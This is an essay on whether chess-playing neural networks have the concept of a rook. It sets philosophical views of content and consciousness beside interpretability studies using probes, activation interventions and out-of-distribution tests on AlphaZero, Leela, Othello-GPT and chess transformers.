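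A weaker version says only that a creature with no capacity for consciousness can't have states with content. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible at first sight, but set it aside because cognitive scientists study people, who are conscious at least some of the time. But the weaker version is the one that matters for a chess engine, and their main argument doesn't refute it. Their objection to it is that Searle never explains why consciousness should make the difference, rather than relative humidity or the time of day.

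### Grounding content in experience

More recent philosophers have tried to explain the connection through a programme called phenomenal intentionality, which starts from phenomenal character, or what it is like to be in a mental state. Terry Horgan, in a 2013 statement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that original intentionality requires states whose phenomenal character is itself directed at something. Uriah Kriegel, Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt have each developed a theory of this kind.

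Pitt argues that we can tell which conscious thought we are having just by having it, and that we couldn't do this unless each thought had a distinctive feel. Thinking that the rook is trapped would then feel different from thinking that the knight is trapped, even without mental pictures or inner speech. Kriegel says unconscious states can have a secondary kind of content, which depends on how an ideal interpreter would read them. On his approach, a chess engine without experience could have at most this kind of content. Mendelovici thinks that experience supplies only part of what we ordinarily count as the content of a thought, and that much of the rest depends on what we would take ourselves to mean.

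The rook is a difficult case for the view that conscious experience alone determines what a thought is about. A strong player's thought "rook takes" may last half a second. It is hard to believe that the whole rule for rook moves is present in how that thought feels, or that it would feel any different if she meant a quook, a piece that moves differently from a rook only in positions she will never see. Her readiness to reject a diagonal move seems to contribute more to making the thought about rooks. Mendelovici's view can accommodate this because it appeals to what the player would accept on reflection as well as to the passing experience. But a machine could have at least some of the same readiness. Experience might still be necessary for a thought to have content even if it can't determine which piece the thought is about, though that would need a separate argument.

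### Two senses of "concept"

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers distinguishes psychological and phenomenal senses of mental terms, which could reduce the disagreement. In the psychological sense, a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in causing and explaining behaviour, while in the phenomenal sense it is a state of conscious experience. Pain fits both senses, since it makes people pull their hands away from a flame and it also hurts. "Concept" could have the same two senses. A machine would have the concept of a rook in the psychological sense if it met the right conditions on functional organisation, causes and history, but this would not settle whether it had the concept in the phenomenal sense.

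A case from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn helps test this proposal. Suppose a grandmaster's brain cells are replaced, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. She goes on playing, explains why her rook belongs on d8, and takes back an illegal move when someone points it out. In an argument aimed at Searle, Pylyshyn suggested that a person in this position would keep talking normally but eventually stop meaning anything. Both sides can agree that she keeps the concept in the psychological sense throughout, while disagreeing about whether she still has it in the experiential sense.

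That may be enough agreement for some researchers. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a commentary on Searle's 1990 paper, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. Steven Pinker complained that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand". If Pinker is right, giving the word two senses is a sensible way to end the argument.

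Searle wouldn't accept that Chalmers's psychological sense describes anything in the machine itself. In his 1999 review, he allows that a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov in a metaphorical sense, because it produces better results, but he says this sense depends on the people who use it. Chalmers's psychological sense concerns causes that operate whether or not anyone is watching, but a concept also has to be about something. If nothing can be about a rook without at least the possibility of experience, the engine has causes, effects and a history but doesn't represent rooks, and calling these a concept in the psychological sense would only give them a new name.

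The disagreement therefore remains even if everyone stops using the word "concept". When the robot's arm closes on nothing at a1 because someone has nudged the rook to b1, accounts that rely on function or structure imply that its record of the rook's position was wrong. Searle would probably say that the record was wrong only for the people who wanted the robot to pick up the rook. But it is hard to see how experience would help, since a feeling of disappointment wouldn't make the record about a1 rather than b1. It seems that a state can be wrong about a rook without experience, although understanding in Searle's sense may require it.

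Whether a machine can have concepts in the experiential sense could stay undecided for a long time. Searle admits that he can't prove that a computer isn't conscious, or that his chair isn't, though he thinks what we know about brains rules both out. His critics argue that if a conscious being and an unconscious one always behaved in the same way, natural selection couldn't have favoured the conscious one. They suspect that calling understanding "real" would then mark no actual difference. Searle replies that the dispute is about what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know they do.

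Having the concept of a rook in the psychological sense shows little about whether a machine's interests matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1974 thought experiment in which Lawrence Davis imagined a giant robot run by offices full of people with telephones, who together carry out all the functions of pain. A functionalist about pain has to say that the robot is in pain. But a chess engine can register that it is about to lose a rook without having any state that does what pain does, let alone one that hurts. To show that losing a rook is bad for the engine itself, someone would need evidence of something like pain, which the engine's ability to represent rooks doesn't provide.

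## What has been found inside chess-playing networks

Researchers can look for a network's representation of the rook without first deciding whether a concept requires conscious experience. They have to find a state that seems to stand for a rook and then show that the network uses it.

### Reading a property from activations

The usual tool for finding such a state is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property of the position from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many positions, record the activations at one layer, and label each position, for instance by whether there is a white rook on a1. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

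*p* = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and *b* is −0.5. The total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 that there is a white rook on a1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels, but doesn't change the network. The researchers then test the probe on positions not used in training.

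The formula is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the rook's position from the moves of the game, and its success would reveal little about the network. McGrath and colleagues also penalise large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations.

Researchers also need controls. They can train a probe on the network's raw input to see whether the network makes the property easier to read. They can replace the labels with random numbers to check that the probe can't fit just any labels. They can also probe a copy of the network with random weights, because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input.

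A probe that passes all these checks still doesn't show that the network uses the state the probe reads. The network might never respond to that state, just as a program never responds to the temperature of its memory cells. The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the property. White's rook is usually on h1 until White castles, so a state that tracked castling could be mistaken for one that tracked the rook.

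Intervention is a stronger test. Researchers change a state and see whether the output changes as it should if the state represents what they think it does. If a state stands for a white rook on a1, erasing it should stop the network from proposing moves for that rook, without much effect on the moves it proposes for other pieces. But McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations may put a network in a condition that never arises in normal play, where its output may make no sense. A convincing intervention therefore has to produce a specific change, not just worse play.

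### What AlphaZero adds to its input

McGrath and colleagues count any function from positions to numbers as a concept, including "there is a white rook on a1". But AlphaZero receives the locations of the rooks as input, so a probe of the input would need only one non-zero weight to read whether the side to move has a rook on a1. Finding the same information in a later layer would show only that the network had kept it. As one would expect, the researchers could read each side's piece count from every layer, even before AlphaZero was trained.

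The more informative results concern properties that the input doesn't state. These were the parts of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and 116 properties that the researchers defined themselves, including forks, pins and contested files. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions drawn from a set of 100,000 human games. For yes-or-no properties, they scored guessing as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1, so a probe that was right 90% of the time would score 0.8.

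Probes detected with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Accuracy for mate threats rose throughout the network. This fits AlphaZero's design, in which each filter covers only a 3×3 block of squares, so information about a rook on a1 takes several layers to reach a queen on a8. The probe results suggest that the network combines the rook's position with the empty squares in between, as it must to detect that the rook can capture the queen.

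A probe could also predict Stockfish's overall score for a position surprisingly well, accounting for more than 75% of the variation after ten layers and from 64,000 training steps onwards. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take some account of them before any search begins.

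In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", information that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Their method searches for a direction in the network's activations that satisfies certain constraints while using as few activations as possible. They kept a direction only if another AI system could learn from it and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

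The researchers turned these directions into chess puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to example positions, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose. In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the queenside.

The study tested only four players and measured their agreement with AlphaZero, but the result suggests that some of these directions correspond to ideas that people can learn and apply to new positions. These ideas are about when to use a rook rather than what a rook is, and the grandmasters needed the concept of a rook to understand them.

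### A board that the model never sees

A network trained only on records of moves is a better test, because it has to infer the positions of the pieces from the moves. The first well-known example used Othello. Players take turns to put discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A game record lists only the square of each new disc, so a reader has to work out which discs have changed colour.

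In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on sequences of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal moves more than 99% of the time. Li's team also tried to read the board from the network's activations, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks reduced the error to between 1.7% and 4.6% in the deeper layers.

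Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four onwards. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researchers classified the discs differently from the network. Both teams also found that when they changed the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed to match.

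Othello has only one kind of piece, so experiments on it can't show whether a network distinguishes rooks from bishops. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) extended the method to chess. He trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on the move text of 16 million games that people had played online. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the Stockfish engine. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorized games.

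Karvonen trained a separate probe for each square, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. He trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in the model's training data and tested them on another 10,000. For the 16-layer model, the best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy of the model.

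Overall accuracy can overstate how well the probe does, because often most squares are empty. Karvonen therefore also reports an F1 score for each kind of piece. This score, which is 1 at best, combines how often the probe is right when it reports that piece with what fraction of the actual pieces it finds.

| What the probe looks for | Trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rook of the player to move | 0.995 | 0.646 |
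| Opponent's rook | 0.987 | 0.647 |
| Knight of the player to move | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| Bishop of the player to move | 0.998 | 0.475 |
| Empty square | 0.997 | 0.818 |

The untrained copy does better on rooks than on knights and bishops, probably because rooks tend to stay in their corners longer. But guessing the usual squares isn't enough to explain the trained model's score. Players castle in most games, and the text doesn't record the rook's move when they do. If the model missed that move, it would have the rook on the wrong square for many moves afterwards, and the probes could hardly be so accurate. So the model also seems to work out moves that the text doesn't mention.

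### Deleting a piece from the internal board

Karvonen then tested whether the model uses this internal board. He took a position where the model was about to move a particular piece, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations. He left the game record unchanged. If the model relies on the internal board, it should now choose moves that are legal without that piece.

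He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The change raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the change, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. With it, some moves went to the square that the deleted piece still occupied on the real board, as expected if the model was treating that square as empty.

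The intervention had side effects. In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder to read. Karvonen raised the share of legal moves to about 98% by adjusting the strength of the change for each move. But he chose each strength by searching for one that produced legal moves, so this figure is an upper bound rather than the result of an independent test.

These results are good evidence that the model uses its record of which squares are occupied, but weaker evidence about rooks. The figures combine all kinds of piece. Also, deleting a rook from the model's internal state should stop the model from moving that piece, whatever kind of piece the state represents. A more specific test would replace the direction for a rook on d4 with the direction for a bishop on d4. If the model then began to move the piece diagonally and stopped moving it along the file, the state would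 have one of the effects that distinguish a rook from other pieces.

In another experiment, Karvonen found a direction that corresponds to the players' skill and subtracted it from the activations. The 16-layer model's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 11.9%, but more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The model can therefore lose most of its skill and still follow the rules. This doesn't show that strategy and rules are completely separate, because Karvonen kept the change small enough to preserve legality. But the model apparently treats illegal moves differently from terrible ones, which a network trained only on game records might not have done.

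### Heads that follow a rook's lines

Like AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero receives the positions of the pieces as input, so the interesting question is how it uses them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version that keeps a separate list of activations for each square and passes information between squares through components called attention heads. They removed Leela's usual search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

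In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Leela finds the knight move. The researchers wanted to know whether it does so because it represents the rook move that comes two turns later.

The researchers used activation patching. They altered the position slightly, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Across about 22,500 puzzles, patching the square where the third move would end, h4 in this example, had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. In log odds, this effect was more than three times the average of the largest effects from squares outside the main moves and the altered part of the board. A probe could also identify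 the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained network.

Leela therefore seems to represent a rook on h4 before the rook gets there. Conventional engines do something similar when they store possible future positions in memory, but Leela acquired this ability through training, without a programmer writing a routine for it. Representing a rook that isn't there yet is part of what Camp requires of a concept, though here it only helps to choose the next move.

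By inspecting examples, the researchers also identified 29 "rook heads", 27 "bishop heads" and 22 "knight heads" among the network's 360 heads. A rook head mostly connects squares that a rook could move between, and the bishop and knight heads do the same for their pieces. In each puzzle, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's destination square. In the example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the odds of the correct move by enough to turn a 50% chance into about 18% or less. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

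This is one of the closest matches anyone has found between a network's parts and a rook's movements. But Leela didn't have to learn the board's lines from scratch, because its designers included in the input for each square a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The researchers also displayed the heads' patterns from randomly chosen squares, most of which probably had no rook on them. "Straight-line heads" may be a better name, especially since a queen moves along the same lines.

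### What changes in the later layers

A network can work out the right move and then choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to each of its layers to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

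The look-ahead that Jenner's team found still worked in these puzzles. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and blocking the connection that carries it back to the first move made the correct move less likely. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers favoured safer moves. When they changed the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

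A representation can affect a network's output without determining it. A network that overlooks a winning rook sacrifice may still represent the sacrifice and what follows from it. If we judge by behaviour alone, we can underestimate what a machine represents, or overestimate it, as with a lookup table that plays perfectly.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are more pessimistic about later layers. They probed an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search, looking for six strategic ideas such as centre control and knight outposts. The probes were about 70–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. They conclude that the network's processing becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move.

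They also made a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The concept closest to the rook was "open files and diagonals". Their best probe recognised it 78.33% of the time in ordinary chess, but 71.25% when they trained it on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960. They describe the overall fall as 10–20%, although the differences in their results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They think the fall shows that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding.

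The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The network may have already used an idea before a late layer, so that layer no longer keeps it in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar decline in AlphaZero, where information about threats and material peaked in early layers. The drop in Chess960 might also occur because the probe's weights, learned from ordinary chess, fit the new positions differently. Lomasov and colleagues used only 40 Chess960 positions for each idea and don't mention testing an untrained network. A player can also know what a rook is while being poor at recognising useful open files.

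### One state or many local rules?

A network could produce a rook's moves without any general representation of the rook, by using a separate rule for each pair of squares, such as "if White has a rook on a1, b1 is empty and c1 doesn't hold a white piece, then a1 to c1 is possible". A rook has 14 possible destinations from each of the 64 squares, so 64 × 14 = 896 rules would cover every rook move except castling, if we ignore whether a move leaves the king in check. That is a small number for a network, since a single layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons.

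Othello-GPT seems to contain local rules. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees with at most four levels of questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 of the layer's 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Some neurons respond when a particular diagonal pattern makes a move to one square legal. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their decision trees, the network still predicted legal moves well.

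The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. On average, the probability of the relevant move fell by 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The difference shows that the neurons help with particular patterns. But the move often remained fairly likely, so they conclude that the network must have other ways to predict it.

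Local rules and a shared representation can also work together. According to research that Singh and colleagues review, Othello-GPT first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. The rules for different lines can use the same record of a disc. Similarly, a chess network might have one state that represents a rook on a1 and 14 separate rules that use it. Such a network would have a representation as well as rules.

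*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the activity of a newer version of Leela into simpler components, called features. In the paper's samples, one feature was active on every square with an enemy knight and on no other squares. Leela applies the same weights to every square, so this feature is the same state wherever the knight stands. Rooks enter the network in the same way, so Leela probably has an equally reusable state for them, mainly because of how its designers arranged the input.

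The network's information about the consequences of a rook's position is more scattered. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. In the position the researchers examined, Black has a rook on f7 and a knight on g7, and White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The feature is correctly active on g7 but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. When the researchers copied the activity from g7 to h7, the probability the network gave to the queen taking on h7 fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as if the rook could defend h7 through the knight.

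This is unusually direct evidence that Leela uses part of what defines a rook: it moves along ranks and can't jump. But the evidence comes from only one position, and the feature covers only ranks. Another feature responds to possible checks along files by either a rook or a queen. Leela seems to divide some of the rook's powers between features and combine others with the queen's, whereas a player thinks of them as belonging to one piece.

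Other work also suggests that parts of chess networks are specialised. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in another network, Maia-3, that activate on the squares involved in tactics such as forks and pins. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one attention head in a small version of Maia-3 suppresses aimless knight moves.

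For the rook, the evidence favours a mixture of reusable states and local rules over either alone. Leela probably has a reusable state for the piece, but no one has found a single component that accounts for everything the piece can do. Karvonen's model is harder to judge because its design doesn't give each square its own activations, and his probes learn separate weights for a rook on each square. The probes would succeed even if the model had 64 unrelated states, one for a rook on each square. Such states would fit poorly with Evans's generality constraint, which requires the same concept of a rook to be usable in different thoughts.

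Researchers could check whether Karvonen's 64 directions share a common part. If so, they could estimate that part from half of the squares, do the same for bishops, and use the results to turn rooks into bishops on the other half. Success on squares not used in the estimates would be strong evidence for one reusable state.

Another test would be to teach the model a new rule. If rooks could no longer move more than four squares, 192 of the 896 local rules would have to change. Researchers could retrain the model on games played under the new rule, leaving out every game in which a rook could have made a longer move on the h-file. The model should stop making long moves on the h-file too if it has one general representation of rook movement, but not if it has only local rules.

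## What play in unfamiliar positions shows

Leaving long h-file moves out of the training games is one way to test whether a network can apply a rule in cases it could not have memorized. Other unfamiliar positions can serve the same purpose, such as one with three white rooks. A player who has never seen such a position can still move the third rook because she knows what a rook is, while a tablebase for endings with one white rook would have no entry for it.

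By the tenth or fifteenth move, many games have reached a position that nobody has recorded, but it usually has a lot in common with recorded ones. A new position is not enough, so researchers use out-of-distribution positions, which are of a kind absent from the training data.

### Boards with too many pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from Lichess, an online chess server. For each position, the network learned to predict the move that Stockfish rated best. They took the method and data from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), but first removed every board where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise only when a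 player promotes a pawn, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The network therefore never trained on a position with three white rooks.

The network has 1,968 possible outputs, one for every move some chess piece could make, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random output would be legal about 1.5% of the time. The researchers recorded how often the network's move was legal and how often it was Stockfish's first choice.

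| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with surplus pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
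| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. A pinned piece shields its own king from attack, so it can't move out of the way. In one puzzle, the network moved a black queen from d5 to g2, which would have been checkmate if it hadn't exposed the black king to White's queen. At least one piece was pinned in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually followed this rule.

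Pins can't explain the illegal moves on the boards with extra rooks and knights, because Black has only a king there and a king can't pin anything. In nearly one position in ten, the network must have made some other mistake, such as moving a piece the wrong way, jumping a rook over another piece, or landing on one of its own pieces. The published figures don't show how many of these mistakes involved rooks.

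The results for starting positions show even less about rooks. Mészáros and colleagues count at most 20 possible first moves in each position, all by pawns or knights, so a network that had learned nothing about how rooks move could still get a perfect score.

The researchers also tracked the order in which the network learned. At first it spread its probability almost evenly over the board. In the puzzle they illustrate, it then learned that it could move only its own pieces and that one of its pawns was blocked, and finally settled on a knight. Across the puzzles, it learned to choose one legal move before it learned to give most of its probability to legal moves. Each of these steps came earlier on familiar boards than on unfamiliar ones. The researchers take the early preference for its own pieces as a sign that the network builds up its knowledge of chess from parts. That is plausible,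 since the rule "move only your own pieces" applies to every kind of piece, but the rule is also the most regular pattern in the data and would probably be the easiest to learn in any case.

### What a third rook can test

These results make it very unlikely that the network plays by recalling whole positions. It had never seen a board with four rooks and fifteen knights, yet it usually found a legal move on such boards.

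The network's input is a line of text that describes the current position and names each piece with a letter, always R for a white rook, so the network doesn't have to discover that there are rooks. A third white rook appears as another R, and a position with three tests whether the network can use what it learned about this letter when the letter appears more often than usual.

A network with only local rules, one for each pair of squares, could do that. None of its 896 rules for rooks would need to depend on how many other rooks there are, so they would work as well for a third rook as for the first. The training games presumably included rooks on all 64 squares, so the network could have learned every rule. The study is therefore good evidence that the network didn't just memorise positions, but it doesn't show that the network has one reusable representation of the rook. To show that,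 the researchers would have needed to keep rooks off certain squares in training, for instance by deleting every position with a rook on d4, and then test the network with a rook there.

The scoring is also lenient because the network has to produce only one legal move per position. If it predicted rook moves poorly, it could move a knight instead. A stricter test would require it to move a particular rook, or would measure the probability it assigns to each rook's legal and illegal moves.

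### Illegal moves in unfamiliar games

Networks given only a record of moves have a harder task. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks, using six sets of games and four training methods. The records give only the starting and finishing squares of each move, so a rook's move from a1 to d1 appears as "a1d1", with no letter for the rook. On ordinary games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

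The researchers then had each network play Black against an opponent designed to confuse it. The opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. It won as soon as the network made an illegal move.

One of the most reliable networks was trained on 16 million Lichess games. The hostile opponent forced it into an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings. When games began with 20 random legal moves instead, ten by each side, the figure was 66.7%, and it rose to 78.5% after 40 random moves and 86.4% after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random got an illegal reply in 49.5% of games after 60 random moves, compared with 10.7% after familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network hadn't captured the abstract rules of chess.

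These figures look far worse than those of Mészáros and colleagues, but they count games instead of moves. A player who makes a legal move 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of making 60 moves without an illegal one. A network could therefore fail in half its games and still have learned most of the rules. The steady increase in failures with longer random openings is more telling, because the rules don't change when the opening is strange.

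The two studies also differ in that one network receives the rook's position, while the other has to work it out from the whole game. An illegal rook move by the second network might therefore only mean that it has the rook's position wrong. Balogh and Jelasity have some evidence against this explanation. They trained probes to read the board from each network's last layer, and another of their opponents tried to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. Of the illegal moves that this opponent forced from the Lichess network, only 19% would have been legal on the board that the probe read, and the rest were illegal on that board too.

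The researchers infer that the board the probe found has little effect on the network's moves. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's experiment, in which deleting a piece from a chess model's internal board changed its moves to match. Both results could be right, because a network may use the board to choose its move before the last layer. Either way, the network seems able to represent where a rook is and still move it illegally.

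### How a rook moves and what it is good for

On the boards with extra rooks and knights, Mészáros and colleagues found that the network's moves were mostly legal but seldom good. It matched Stockfish's first choice 2% of the time and chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 13.8% of the time. I estimate that White has about 65 legal moves on an average board of this kind, so a player who picked one at random would score about 1.5% and 15%. By this measure, the network was hardly better than chance at choosing between legal moves.

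The measure may be too harsh. White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves would win, and the move Stockfish ranks first may only win a little sooner. Having the network finish the games would have been more informative. It had at least two rooks in every position, and beginners learn to checkmate a lone king with two rooks by using them in turn to drive it to the edge of the board.

The results from complete games are less extreme. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, where it still made legal moves 99.36% of the time. Some of its opening habits seem to have carried over. From the 959 Chess960 starting positions, it moved the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 72% of the time, while Stockfish did so 28% of the time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*,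 a smaller network's rating on Lichess was 2054 in ordinary fast games but 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. Mészáros's network, by contrast, had almost the same Lichess rating in both, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces makes them weaker too.

The researchers also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it came last in the tournament. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Nothing in its input indicated that the aim had changed, so its poor results don't show that it would ignore a new aim if given one. Its greater success as Black doesn't show that it adapted either, since capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too.

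Horde also supports the view that how a rook moves is part of the concept of a rook and strategic advice isn't. Black's rooks are still rooks at the start of a Horde game, even though advice about open files is of little use then because pawns fill most of the board.

Strategy may still matter, however. Shannon's random player moves its rooks correctly but never uses those moves to achieve anything. Someone with the concept should be able to work out at least some of what a rook is good for from how it moves. She should see, for instance, that it can take an undefended queen at the other end of an open file, even on a very strange board. This is different from remembering that a rook is worth five pawns. The puzzles with surplus pieces test this ability better than the starting positions do, because they usually have only one good move. The network fully solved 54.7% of them, compared with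 58.8% of the familiar puzzles, so it could apply some of its tactical knowledge to new kinds of board.

### What a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a network's understanding of a game by giving it a few examples of a new task. If the network has learned to use the board position, it should then give the same answer whenever the position is the same, even if different moves led to it.

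Researchers took networks already trained on 20 million games of Othello and gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They then trained each network on 100 labelled examples and looked at how it labelled other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. One score measured how often a network gave the same label to different sequences that led to the same board. Another measured how well it distinguished between different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

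One of the networks was a transformer, the type behind most language models. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 for treating the same board alike, no better than an untrained copy's 0.708. It scored 0.624 for keeping different boards apart, worse than the untrained copy's 0.843. Training on Othello made four other types of network better at treating the same board alike, but also made them worse at keeping different boards apart.

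Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.625 when their legal moves differed but 0.458 when their legal moves were the same. In chess, this grouping could hide the difference between a rook and a bishop. Suppose we swap White's a1 rook with the c1 bishop before the game starts. Neither piece can move yet, so White has the usual 20 legal first moves. A network that predicted only the next move would not need to distinguish the two boards.

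The same paper also contains evidence that learning to predict moves helps with new tasks. The transformer was 95.6% accurate at classifying boards by whether they had more black or more white discs, compared with 75.4% for one with no earlier training on Othello. It also did better at comparing the two halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges. So the network had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't treat each board as a unit when learning arbitrary labels.

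In their best-known example, the researchers trained a transformer that learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that this failure depended on how Vafa's team had set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Their network predicted the next position by fitting an ellipse when it could use a long history of positions, but developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when it was limited to the most recent ones.

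The chess studies differ in a similar way. The network that usually made legal moves on strange boards received only the current position, while the networks Balogh and Jelasity tested received the whole game. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks also differed in size and training. But it is a good reason not to conclude from one network's failure that networks in general can't learn what a rook is.

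### Using a map and making one

It isn't obvious what else we should expect from a machine that succeeds with the rook. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes five achievements and pairs each with a further ability it doesn't guarantee. The table replaces Wu's more general descriptions with rook examples.

| Achievement | Example | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Recognising a rook as the same kind of piece on different boards | Learning to recognise a new kind of piece |
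| Applying | Making legal rook moves in new positions | Discovering the rule for those moves |
| Acquiring from a description | Moving a new piece correctly after receiving its rule | Working out the rule from sample moves |
| Acquiring from examples | Moving a new piece correctly after seeing sample moves | Choosing which moves to try in order to find the rule |
| Retaining | Still moving the new piece correctly in a later game | Remembering it for longer, or remembering many more |

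Wu argues that a system's perfect use of what it has learned doesn't show whether it can learn something new. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so that both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. If both then received reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different region, one might draw a new map while the other kept its old one. We could not have discovered this difference by asking any number of questions about the first region.

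The argument carries over to chess. We could copy a network that moves rooks perfectly and disable the learning procedure in the copy. The two would give identical answers on all 306 million arrangements of pieces along a rook's lines, but only the original could learn a new piece.

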